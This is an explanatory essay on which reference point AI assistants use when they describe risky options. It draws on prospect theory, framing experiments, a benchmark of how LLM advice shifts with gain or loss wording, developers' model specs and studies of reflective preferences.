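# Default frames for AI assistants that present risky options

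## Why can't an assistant describe a risk without choosing a reference point?

People ask AI assistants about investments, medical treatments and job offers. Many of these questions involve a risky option, meaning one with more than one possible outcome. An assistant has to describe those outcomes in words, and the same outcome can be described in several ways. For example, an operation that 90 in 100 patients survive is also one during which 10 in 100 die. Psychologists call each of these equivalent descriptions of the same options, outcomes and probabilities a frame. A default frame is the one an assistant uses when the user hasn't asked for a particular frame. Few users will think to ask, so most will get the default.

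Since the early 1980s psychologists have shown that people who read different but equivalent descriptions of the same options often choose differently. Much of the difference comes from the reference point, the level from which a person counts outcomes as gains or losses. This level is often, but not always, what the person has now. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, give the example of an employee who may experience a raise as a loss because everyone else in the office got a larger one.

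Designers can choose among several defaults for an assistant. It could describe outcomes as changes from what the user has now, as the total the user will end up with, or as differences from what the user expected. It could also include the user's other risks, show several frames at once, or ask the user which reference point to use. Each of these defaults is a decision about the reference point, even when it leaves the user to pick one.

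### One offer, four wordings

Take Maya, an invented saver with $40,000 in the bank. She can accept a sure gain of $500, or she can take an even chance of gaining $4,000 or losing $2,000. The gamble's expected gain, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is half of $4,000 minus half of $2,000, or $1,000. On average, then, the gamble pays twice what the sure offer pays, and it could also leave her poorer than she is today. She asks an assistant to lay out the options. All of these answers would be accurate:

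| What the assistant could write | Where the count starts |
|---|---|
| "You can gain $500 for certain, or take an even chance of gaining $4,000 or losing $2,000." | $40,000, her savings now |
| "You can have $40,500 for certain, or an even chance of having $44,000 or $38,000." | No level in the wording |
| "The $500 is yours if you want it. Giving it up for the gamble means an even chance of ending $3,500 better off or $2,500 worse off." | $40,500, her savings if she takes the sure offer |
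| "You will have at least $38,000 either way. The safe option adds $2,500 to that. The gamble has an even chance of adding $6,000 or nothing." | $38,000, the worst result possible |

Anyone who knows that Maya starts with $40,000 can convert any of these descriptions into any other with simple arithmetic. But the gamble's bad result is a $2,000 loss relative to her present savings, a $2,500 loss relative to the sure offer, and no loss at all relative to the worst case. Every other result is a loss relative to $44,000, the best result on offer.

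Describing the outcomes as totals leaves Maya to supply the reference point. Totals mention no gain or loss, and business teachers have long recommended them as the standard description, but she will probably compare a figure like $38,000 with something, most obviously the $40,000 she knows is in her account.

### Why the starting level matters

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people respond to changes in wealth. Their account, prospect theory, centers on a value function, a curve that assigns a subjective worth to each gain and each loss. They thought the traditional economic account, in which the reference point should not matter, was psychologically unrealistic. Under that account, decision analysts describe a $20 bet on a coin as a choice between present wealth, W, and an even chance of W + $20 or W − $20, without mentioning gains or losses.

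The value curve is zero at the reference point. It flattens in both directions, so going from a $100 gain to a $200 gain counts for more than going from $1,100 to $1,200, and the same is true of losses. It is also considerably steeper for losses than for gains, so a loss gets more weight than a gain of the same size. This is called loss aversion. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's samples, most undergraduates turned down a coin toss that could lose them $10 unless they could win at least $30.

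A simple version of the value function keeps the steeper slope for losses but drops the curvature. A gain of x counts as x, and a loss of x counts as −2x. Under this rule, risking $10 on a fair coin flip is worth it only if the prize is above $20, so the rule accepts somewhat more risk than those undergraduates did. A factor of two is still well supported as an average. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Healthcare Economist (2024), in *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion*, compared that mean with two estimates outside this range, an earlier pooled figure of 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles and Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25. Two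 is a round number for a typical person, and many users will be more or less loss-averse than that.

A shift of reference point can change a decision. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes a bettor who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. Measured from the money he has now, he could gain $140 or lose $10. Measured from the money he brought with him, he could break even or lose $150.

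If losses count double, the bet is attractive from the bettor's present position when the horse has better than a 1-in-8 chance, because a gain of 140 has to make up for a loss of 10 that counts as 20. Measured from that morning, every outcome except a win is a loss, so the doubling applies to all of them equally and cancels out. A chance of just over 1 in 15 is then enough. Tversky and Kahneman cite the popularity of long shots in the last race of the day as a sign that many bettors do count from the morning.

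### The disease problem

In the best-known demonstration, Kahneman and Tversky asked 152 people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. Most people (72%) chose the sure option.

Another 155 people read the same story with the programmes worded differently. Under one, 400 people would die. The other had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. Only 22% chose the sure option.

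Saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as letting 400 die, so the two groups faced identical choices. The "saved" wording makes each survivor a gain compared with all 600 dying, while the "die" wording makes each death a loss compared with everyone living. Neither version states its starting point, but respondents evidently adopted it along with the numbers.

The reversal depends on the bend in the curve, and loss aversion by itself does not account for it. Under the doubled-loss rule, the sure option and the gamble tie in both the "saved" version (200 against a third of 600) and the "die" version (800 against two-thirds of 1,200). With the bend, saving 200 people feels worth more than a third of saving 600, which favours the sure option, while 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. People also give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which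 strengthens both preferences. An assistant's wording can therefore sway a user even when every outcome lies on one side of the baseline.

Together, the two groups' choices violated what decision theorists call invariance, the requirement that preferences not change when only the description of the options changes. As Tversky and Kahneman (1986) put it in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, two descriptions that a person would, on reflection, see as versions of the same problem should lead that person to the same choice. They thought the principle so basic that theorists usually take it for granted. Yet violations were as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones, and respondents who saw their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled.

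The same pattern appears with money. In the 1986 paper, Tversky and Kahneman told 126 people to assume they were $300 richer than today and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. Of these, 72% chose the sure gain. The researchers told another 128 people to assume they were $500 richer and to choose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. Of these, 64% chose the gamble. Both groups were choosing between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $500 or $300 richer.

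The same paper reports a study of a medical choice similar to one a patient might ask an assistant about. Respondents compared surgery with radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some read that 90 of 100 surgical patients live through the operation and the period after it, and that all 100 radiation patients live through treatment. Others read the same outcomes as deaths, 10 of 100 for surgery and none for radiation. Only 18% of those given survival figures preferred radiation, and the share was markedly higher among those given death figures. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible to this effect than patients.

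### Why "just state the facts" does not help

Sticking to the facts doesn't spare an assistant from choosing a reference point. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are both true, but each implies a different starting level, so someone has to decide which to write. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) worked through 81 variants of the framing effect and point out that the usual pattern can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether a description includes only the good outcomes, only the bad ones, or both.

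Framing effects can persist even when the description of each option gives both halves of the outcome. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested 1,697 people whose make-up closely matched the US Census. Of these, 477 chose between completely described options, and a framing effect remained. The 2024 experiment had also found one, but only 97 people there had seen complete descriptions. DeKay concluded that mismatched descriptions cause only part of the classic result. An assistant should still give complete descriptions because they leave less out, but they do not make its wording neutral.

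It is also harder to say what a complete description would include when the risk involves money. A disease has two obvious baselines, everyone dead and everyone alive, but Maya could count from her savings today, last year's balance, the deposit she needs for a flat, or what her sister earned on a similar offer. Tversky and Kahneman list adaptation, social norms, expectations and aspirations among the things that set people's reference points, and an assistant that tried to cover them all would have no natural place to stop.

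### One rule, many users

Human advisers also have to choose a reference point, but each adviser's habits affect only that adviser's clients. Other advisers may word the same choice differently, so the effects of their habits would at least partly cancel out. An assistant's default applies to everyone who asks. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people ask about a choice like Maya's and a particular wording tips 5 in every 100 of them toward the gamble. That wording would move 50,000 decisions in the same direction.

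Users are also unlikely to notice the effect of the wording. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1981 that people with a firm preference are normally unaware of alternative frames and of how those frames might affect that preference. Maya sees only one wording, so she can't compare her choice with the choices of people who saw another. She may even take the wording as a hint, as a patient might hear a warning when a doctor talks about deaths. The assistant may not correct for the wording either. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave similar problems to the models themselves in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, and the wording changed the models' choices too.

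Research on how people respond to a chatbot's wording is recent and uneven. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people work through six classic decision problems with a chatbot, one of them modelled on the disease problem. Participants showed framing effects and also leaned toward whichever option the chatbot presented as the status quo. A more demanding conversation beforehand strengthened some of these effects, which is a problem for assistants because people often bring them complicated questions.

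In a related experiment with 1,100 people, reported in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a chatbot offered choices such as "remain" at one college or "move" to another. The labels shifted choices, though not in every scenario. But the chatbot also told participants which job they already held, so the situation changed along with the wording, and the result does not isolate the effect of framing. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots appealing to particular values changed how 336 participants would set US defence spending, compared with a neutral chatbot. Appeals to values are a looser kind of framing than equivalent descriptions of a gamble.

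In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how they split the money. The experiment tested advice, not frames, so it does not contradict the other results. It is still a reason for caution about assuming that effects found in imaginary choices apply to someone's savings, although Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 that framing effects persisted with real payoffs.

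### Framing and deceiving

Choosing a frame is different from deceiving, which leaves the user with a false belief about what could happen or how likely it is. Maya knows her own balance, so from each wording of her offer she can work out that she is choosing between $40,500 for certain and an even chance of $44,000 or $38,000. She could not work this out from a message that mentioned the possible $4,000 gain but left out the possible $2,000 loss. That message would not count as a frame, because it would no longer describe the same gamble.

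A wording that passes the check can still do harm. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a physician could sway a patient's decision "without distorting or suppressing information", and without meaning to. Lobbyists for the credit card industry chose their frame deliberately. They insisted that shops call the price difference between cash and card a cash discount, never a card surcharge, because customers give up a discount more readily than they accept a surcharge. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman called adopting a frame "an ethically significant act" when it affects how people later experience the outcome. A broker that earns a fee whenever a client gambles could choose its assistant's default frame to encourage gambling, and every number the assistant gave Maya would still be correct.

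## Which frame do assistants use today when nobody chooses one?

Often neither the company behind an assistant nor the user has thought about frames. In those cases, the best evidence so far suggests that a good deal depends on how the user words the question. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAMEBENCH-HPS, a benchmark for large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT. It tests whether their advice changes when a user states the same probability as a chance of failure instead of a chance of success.

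### Same odds, different advice

One of the researchers' questions comes from a user considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. In the gain version, the user gives the investment a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome. In the loss version, the user gives it a 40% chance of not having a positive financial outcome. A third version, meant to be neutral, puts the estimated probability of a positive outcome at 60%. Because this version, like the gain version, names only the good outcome, the researchers treated comparisons with it as secondary.

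GPT-5 drafted 288 scenarios, and the team kept and refined 240, split evenly among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer disputes. Each scenario appeared with four probabilities of success (20, 40, 60 and 80%) and in three wordings, which made 2,880 questions. Two reviewers checked that the gain and loss versions described the same decision and added no other cue. Seven models then answered every question separately, without access to the other wordings. Each answer had to contain a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), a short explanation, and ratings from 1 to 5, including one for how risky the action was.

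In 32.4% of the 6,644 complete sets of answers, the recommendation under gain wording differed from the one under loss wording. Only 42 sets (0.63%) reversed between yes and no, and all the other changes moved into or out of "uncertain". In 1,301 sets the model was uncertain under gain wording and advised against the action under loss wording, and in 681 it said yes under gain wording and was uncertain under loss wording. Those two shifts make up 92% of all the changes, so when the recommendation changed, it was almost always more cautious under loss wording.

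A move from "uncertain" to "no" matters because it gives the user a reason to stop, when she could still have talked herself into the investment after hearing "it depends." Checking only for reversals would have missed almost all of the effect.

| Model | Recommendation changed with the wording | Recommendation reversed between yes and no |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
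| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

These models date from 2024 to 2026, and newer ones may do better. But GPT-5 did slightly worse than the smaller, older GPT-4.1-mini, so there is no obvious trend toward improvement.

Language models can also give different answers to an identical question, so Zhang and colleagues checked how much of the effect was noise. For three of the models and 32 scenarios, they rewrote the questions in a conversational style and asked each one three times. Answers disagreed 7.1% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.3% of the time when the wordings were opposite.

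The wording mattered most when success was unlikely. On the five-point risk scale, loss wording added about 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20% and 0.11 points when it was 80%. This may be because an 80% chance of failure sounds far worse than a 20% chance of success, while an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure both sound fairly reassuring.

The effect also shows up in the text users read. Three people rated 140 pairs of answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They rated the answers to loss-worded questions as presenting the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and steering the user more firmly (3.55 against 3.23). The raters agreed with each other only moderately, so these averages are rough.

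### The user's wording as the default

An assistant that behaves like this uses the user's wording as its default frame. The user may not have chosen that wording either. If Maya copies "a chance to gain $4,000" from the broker's advertisement into her question, the broker has framed the question for both her and the assistant. She may think she is getting a second opinion when the assistant's advice already leans toward the broker's.

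In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the advice changed with the wording of the question, even though the wording came from a template and carried no information about anyone's worries. They accept that some variation may be justified when a question leaves out what the user wants. Following the user's wording can make sense, since a person who writes about a 40% chance of failure may be worried about failing, and a good human adviser would notice. But without asking, a model can't reliably tell a worried user from one who is quoting a leaflet.

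Loss wording can make assistants more likely to gamble. Chandramouli and Gernand had six models choose between a safe option and a gamble in problems built like the disease problem. When given no further information, the models picked the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. GPT-4.1 picked it every time under gain wording and 38% of the time under loss wording.

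The two results are compatible because the startup question describes only the risky option, while the disease problem describes both. In the startup question, loss wording states the investment's chance of failure but leaves out the alternative, keeping the money, so it counts against investing. In the disease problem, loss wording presents the safe option as 400 certain deaths, which only the gamble might prevent. Loss wording could therefore discourage a user who asks "should I do this?" from taking a risk and encourage a user who asks "which of these two should I pick?" to take one.

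Giving models more information somewhat reduces the effect of wording. Chandramouli and Gernand let the models read up to four cards about the options, on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case, before choosing. With two cards, the gap between wordings was smaller in every model. With four, it had nearly vanished for GPT-4.1, but for GPT-4o-mini it was 66 points, up from 60 without cards. Most of the cards also counted against the gamble, which could have pushed models toward the safe option whatever the wording.

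Models that reason at length before answering may be less easily swayed by the frame. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the frame affected the risky choices of conversational models but not those of reasoning models. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, and their advice changed in about a third of the sets in FRAMEBENCH-HPS. The wording may matter more when a model gives open-ended advice than when it picks between two fully specified options.

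### Rewriting the question

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on the same three models and 32 scenarios. One was to instruct the models to work out the chances of success and failure and base their recommendations on those, not on the phrasing. This cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 22.8%, so about two-thirds of the effect remained.

The other remedy, called probability canonicalization, rewrote the question before the model read it. Whether the user had mentioned the 60% or the 40%, the model received one sentence giving both. The share of changed recommendations fell to 6.7%. This is a small example of a canonical representation, a standard description that replaces all equivalent ones.

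The 6.7% is less surprising than it looks because the rewriting gives the gain and loss versions the same probability sentence, and the rest of the question was already the same. The model is in effect answering one question twice, and its answers disagree about as often as they did when the researchers repeated a question. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the models became better at handling frames. It does suggest that developers should fix the wording before it reaches the model, because asking the model to ignore the framing works much less well.

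Even the standard sentence involves a choice, since it puts success first. The researchers did not compare it with a version that puts failure first. Only the model saw both halves, so we can't tell from the result whether users would benefit from seeing both.

This remedy is much harder to apply to money than to probabilities. Every probability of success has exactly one matching probability of failure, so a sentence that gives both is complete. Maya's $38,000 has no single matching figure, because the size of the loss depends on the amount she measures it from. FRAMEBENCH-HPS doesn't vary that starting amount, and its questions don't state how much the investor could gain or lose. They mention a "positive financial outcome", which assumes a reference point. An $8,000 stake that is worth $8,100 after five years is positive compared with the original stake but disappointing compared with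 a savings account.

The benchmark also measures only consistency, so a model that answered "no" to every question would get a perfect score. Most of the scenarios have no correct answer, because they don't specify what the person wants, and nobody acted on the advice. The 32.4% rate therefore shows that advice depends on wording, but not which wording led to better advice or how many users would have decided differently.

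### What assistants write by themselves

Users often ask about an option without describing its odds or outcomes, so the assistant has to supply the wording. Most research on the framing that models add themselves is about summaries.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labeled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, so the models tended to play down praise. All of the models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, were small or old by current standards.

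The same team then tested whether such changes affect people. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or AI-written summaries of products such as headsets and radios. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The researchers had deliberately picked examples with extreme changes of tone, such as a negative review that became a positive summary. In the team's earlier figures for electronics reviews, that change happened only 1.4 to 2.2% of the time, depending on the model. The experiment shows that a large change of tone can sway buyers, but the 32-point gap can't be used to estimate the effect of an ordinary summary.

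Quan's *Soft Deception by Design* found a tilt in the opposite direction. AI summaries of hotel reviews made the reviews sound better than they were, especially for low-quality hotels and hotels with few reviews. Quan argues that such summaries may meet the US Federal Trade Commission's definition of deception. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compares 27 systems that summarize news, using "framing" to mean the angle a summary takes on a story. Large models such as GPT-4 and Claude framed their summaries more often than small ones, although within a single family of models the larger versions framed slightly less.

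None of this work is about reference points. An assistant could describe Maya's gamble in favorable or unfavorable terms whether it measures outcomes from $40,000, $40,500 or $38,000. A limited search found no study of which reference point assistants use unprompted. The experiment on headsets and radios also does not show how people would decide after reading an AI-written description of an operation or an investment.

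Measuring an assistant's own reference point would take care, because its answers may follow the wording of the question. Researchers could present Maya's offer to an assistant in all four wordings and record the amount from which each answer measures gains and losses. The assistant would have its own default if that amount were always $40,000, but if it changed with the question, the user would be setting it.

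### What developers' rules require

Developers such as OpenAI publish rules about neutrality. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version, released on October 29, 2026 and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, includes human agency among its five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. When OpenAI announced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it spoke of "avoiding steering users with an agenda".

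Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept objectivity as one of its firmer defaults when it removed most of its detailed guidance on style. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has told ChatGPT that she is a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless she has asked for a partisan view.

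These rules would exclude an answer that hid Maya's possible loss. But all four wordings of her offer would pass, since they are accurate and complete and none is written to push an agenda. A requirement to give both sides, the gains and the losses, doesn't determine which wording to use either, because whether $38,000 is a loss depends on the starting level.

It is unclear whether a reference point falls under the rules for style or the rules for objectivity. Infobae reports that OpenAI wants the manner of a response to adapt to each user's preferences, so a reference point should vary from user to user if it is a matter of style. If it is a matter of objectivity, it should stay the same until someone explicitly asks for another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Maya's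 offer would be one of those difficult cases.

Anthropic's comparable document for its Claude models is the Claude Constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. That emphasis doesn't by itself supply a starting level, because an honest and caring adviser could count gains and losses from Maya's savings or from the worst case.

The rules also apply more strictly to some companies than to others. In March 2026, OpenAI described a commitment never to use system messages (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user types anything) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. A broker that builds an assistant on an OpenAI model writes its own system message, and the Spec lets developers ask for a particular perspective. Other rules might still stop the broker from misleading its clients,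 but a preference for measuring outcomes from the worst case would be hard to call misleading.

The most useful guidance comes from an example about job offers, which Infobae also reports. When the model helps someone compare offers, it can use priorities the person has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. With the same approach, the assistant would tell Maya that it is measuring outcomes from her current savings and that she can ask for another reference point. Maya would then know the default, but OpenAI would still have to choose it.

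OpenAI offers something like a standard for that decision in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The model should consider how the user might respond to "overlooked consequences, or an opportunity to think more deliberately". It should not treat its own prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made, because that risks "paternalism or worse". By this standard, a wording is a poor default if Maya would change her choice after seeing the alternatives and thinking again. The assistant can't identify such a wording from the numbers in her offer, so someone has to find out what people choose after seeing the other wordings.

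## What makes a default frame principled, and how are reflective preferences measured?

Maya's reflective preference is what she would choose after seeing the other wordings of her offer, understanding them and thinking again. Researchers have measured something close to reflective preferences for investments and small gambles, but they have done much less for gain and loss wordings, which matter most here. Matching reflective preferences is also not enough to make a frame a good default, because a frame that would lead Maya to the right choice is no use if the assistant needs facts about her that it doesn't have.

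### Five tests for a default

| Test | What a developer has to find out | How a default could fail Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective match | Do people who see only this frame choose what they would choose after seeing the others and reconsidering? | She takes the gamble, but would have taken the $500 after comparing the wordings. |
| Stability | Does the assistant keep the same frame however the user words the question? | She pastes in a line from the broker's advertisement, and the answer adopts the broker's starting level. |
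| Computability | Does the assistant know enough to use the frame? | The frame calls for her total savings, and she hasn't mentioned them. |
| Resistance to manipulation | Can someone with an interest in her choice pick the reference point? | The broker has the assistant count from $38,000, so the gamble never shows a loss. |
| Comprehension | Can the user explain what might happen to her and how likely it is? | She reads "adding $6,000 or nothing" as a profit on top of her $40,000. |

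Stability is the easiest of these to check, with the method Zhang and colleagues used for chances of success and failure. A short quiz can measure comprehension. Reflective match is much harder to check because people have to make a choice, see the alternatives and choose again.

The test that should count most is whether a frame leads people to choices they would endorse on reflection. Counting from the worst possible result would do well on several of the other tests. The assistant could work out that result from the offer alone and use it regardless of what the user wrote, and most people could follow the arithmetic. But this frame would present every gamble as a set of gains, which might lead many people to take risks they would reject on reflection.

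The tests can also conflict. A reference point tailored to what Maya cares about might match her reflective preference better than any fixed rule. But the assistant would have to guess what she cares about, and a broker could arrange for it to guess in the broker's favor.

### Watching people reconsider

Nobody can observe what a person would choose with unlimited time and no mistakes, so researchers prompt people to reconsider their choices and record what changes. They may repeat the question, ask people to write down their reasons, explain a principle of rational choice and ask whether people want to follow it, or show two descriptions of the same choice side by side.

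With all of these methods, the harder a researcher works to make people notice a conflict in their answers, the more likely those people are to change an answer because they think the researcher wants them to. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Repeating the question creates little of this pressure, but it may leave a misunderstanding uncorrected.

The most thorough experiment with paired descriptions is by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell students, averaging about 21 years old, to imagine choosing investments for retirement. Each amount was what the student could spend per year from age 65, after tax, with no other income.

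All the choices came from one decision tree. In one version, a 35-year-old could pick a safe portfolio that paid $100,000 a year in retirement, or a risky one. The risky portfolio had an even chance of doing well or badly by age 50, when the investor would choose again. If it had done well, the options were a sure $150,000 a year or an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it had done badly, the options were a sure $72,000 or an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

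The researchers presented parts of this tree in seven frames. A student might see one of the age-50 choices alone, or with the paths not taken grayed out. She might make both age-50 choices in advance, or plan everything from age 35. She might also compare two complete plans, shown on the tree, as two-step gambles, or as single gambles with the chances multiplied out. The format of the plans affected students' choices. In one comparison, 25% of students picked a particular plan when it appeared as a two-step gamble, and 43% did when it appeared as a single gamble.

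Each student first made 37 choices across the seven frames. The software then found pairs of conflicting answers, showed each pair on one screen and asked whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change either answer to match the other, keep both or swap both. The software also included some placebo pairs, in which the answers already agreed.

Next, the researchers looked for circular preferences, such as preferring one plan to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. When they found any, they asked the student to rank those plans, though the student could refuse. Then they repeated both steps. They invited 275 of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came and repeated the exercise, most with different amounts of money.

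### What the students changed

Among the students who returned for the second session, conflicts between frames fell from 22.4% of those possible at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students shown a conflicting pair revised it toward consistency 46.0% of the time, but they changed only 1.9% of the placebo pairs, so being asked again was not enough to make them change their answers.

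| What differed between the two descriptions | Conflicts at the start | Conflicts at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A later choice alone, or with the paths not taken grayed out | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Choosing at age 50, or deciding in advance | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Deciding in advance without having faced the safe option, or after turning it down | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Choosing step by step, or between complete plans | 24.1% | 11.0% |
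| Plans on the tree, or as two-step gambles | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Two-step gambles, or single gambles | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| All pairs | 22.4% | 8.4% |

Students' reasons mostly fit the idea of correcting an error. After revising conflicting answers, 45.7% said they had made a mistake the first time, and 38.4% said answering the questions had changed what they wanted. The second reason is less reassuring because those students may have either discovered a preference or formed a new one during the experiment. Among students who kept conflicting answers, 56.8% said the situations really were different, and 24.9% said they liked some of the options equally.

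A student can become consistent by settling on either of two answers, so consistency alone doesn't show that she has found the better one. Benjamin and colleagues therefore compared students' answers across the two sessions. First answers matched 68.1% of the time and final answers 72.2%, against about 49% for random choice. This suggests that reconsidering moved students toward the same preferences each time, but only slightly. Even among students who faced identical amounts in both sessions, more than a fifth of the final answers differed.

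When the students reconsidered, their choices shifted only slightly toward the riskier options. The researchers also fitted a statistical model that treats inconsistent answers as errors around a stable attitude to risk. In that model, average risk aversion showed no systematic change, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. On this interpretation, the students had been fairly tolerant of risk all along, and some of their early cautious choices were errors. The researchers acknowledge that this conclusion depends on the model being right.

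Economists call a frame revelatory if people's first choices in it are close to the choices they make in it after reconsidering. An assistant could use such a frame by default and skip the reconsidering. Benjamin and colleagues tested all seven of their frames and found that none was revelatory. Students didn't even revise toward the frames that looked simplest, which surprised the researchers. An assistant therefore shouldn't assume that the plainest description is the one people would endorse on reflection.

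### The conflict that did not go away

One kind of conflict was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the beginning (13.9%), though the rate rose and fell in between. It arose when students made the age-50 choices in advance. One frame showed the safe portfolio only in gray, so students didn't have to decide about it, while the other had them turn it down first. The outcomes at age 50 were the same either way. The paper's introduction attributes this exception to a similarly named principle about grayed-out paths, but its table of results shows that conflicts with that principle fell to 3.8%.

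A reference point could explain it. Someone who gave up a sure $100,000 and then did badly might see the sure $72,000 as a loss and gamble to get back to $108,000. Benjamin and colleagues' model of this kind predicts that turning down the safe portfolio makes people more willing to take risks later. The reconsidered choices didn't fit that prediction, because about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. Some people may really care about what they gave up, but they don't all respond in the same way.

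The same could be true of Maya. If she turns down the $500 and loses $2,000, she may feel $2,500 down. Some people apparently keep making this comparison after thinking it over, and a default that never mentions the $500 as something she is giving up would leave it out. But always mentioning it would press the comparison on everyone else. The conflict affected only about one in seven of the possible pairs in the experiment, so it would be a mistake to build a default for everyone around it.

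### What the experiment leaves out

The choices were hypothetical, and the participants were students deciding about a retirement more than 40 years away. The researchers also found flaws in their design. The screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other in another, which hints at an error. Plans kept the same letters in every frame, which could have tipped students off that their answers should match. Sessions took about an hour, and the researchers consider the procedure too long and complicated to use directly for financial advice. An assistant couldn't use it with every user either.

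The most serious gap is that none of the frames described anything as a gain or a loss. Every payoff was a yearly amount to live on, with no starting level for comparison, so all seven frames in effect used final states. The experiment shows that people will correct many of the conflicts that come from drawing the same gamble in different ways, but not whether they would do the same when one description mentions a $2,000 loss and another a total of $38,000. The researchers suggest trying the procedure on choices where loss aversion matters.

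The older evidence on gains and losses is less encouraging. Kahneman and Tversky asked some people both versions of the disease problem within a few minutes, then confronted them with their conflicting answers. Even after rereading the problems, they still wanted the sure option when the wording was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about lives lost, but they also wanted to give the same answer to both. Kahneman and Tversky compared the effect to an optical illusion, which persists after the viewer has measured the lines. But they don't say how many people reacted this way, and they don't mention a structured chance to revise.

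Benjamin and colleagues review other researchers' milder ways of getting people to think about the lives-saved and lives-lost wordings. Having participants write down reasons before choosing eliminated the effect of wording on their choices in one experiment by Miller and Fagley, and reduced but did not eliminate it in three experiments by Sieck and Yates. Neither team analyzed what people wrote, and writing out reasons can make some kinds of judgment worse.

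In two further studies, by McNeil, Pauker and Tversky and by Druckman, some participants saw both wordings together. The share of these participants who chose the risky option was between the shares for the two separate wordings. Druckman took the combined wording as a measure of preferences free of any frame. McNeil and colleagues were rightly more cautious. An intermediate share could come from people who had all made up their minds or from people who were still torn, and neither study recorded what the same person chose under each wording.

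Nobody in this literature appears to have run the Cornell procedure on gains and losses. That would mean asking each person about the same gamble described as a gain, a loss and a total, pointing out any conflict between her answers, offering her every way of resolving it, and repeating the exercise weeks later. Until someone does this, claims about reflective preferences for reference points rest mainly on Kahneman and Tversky's brief report and on experiments with other kinds of frame.

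### Are the conflicts mistakes?

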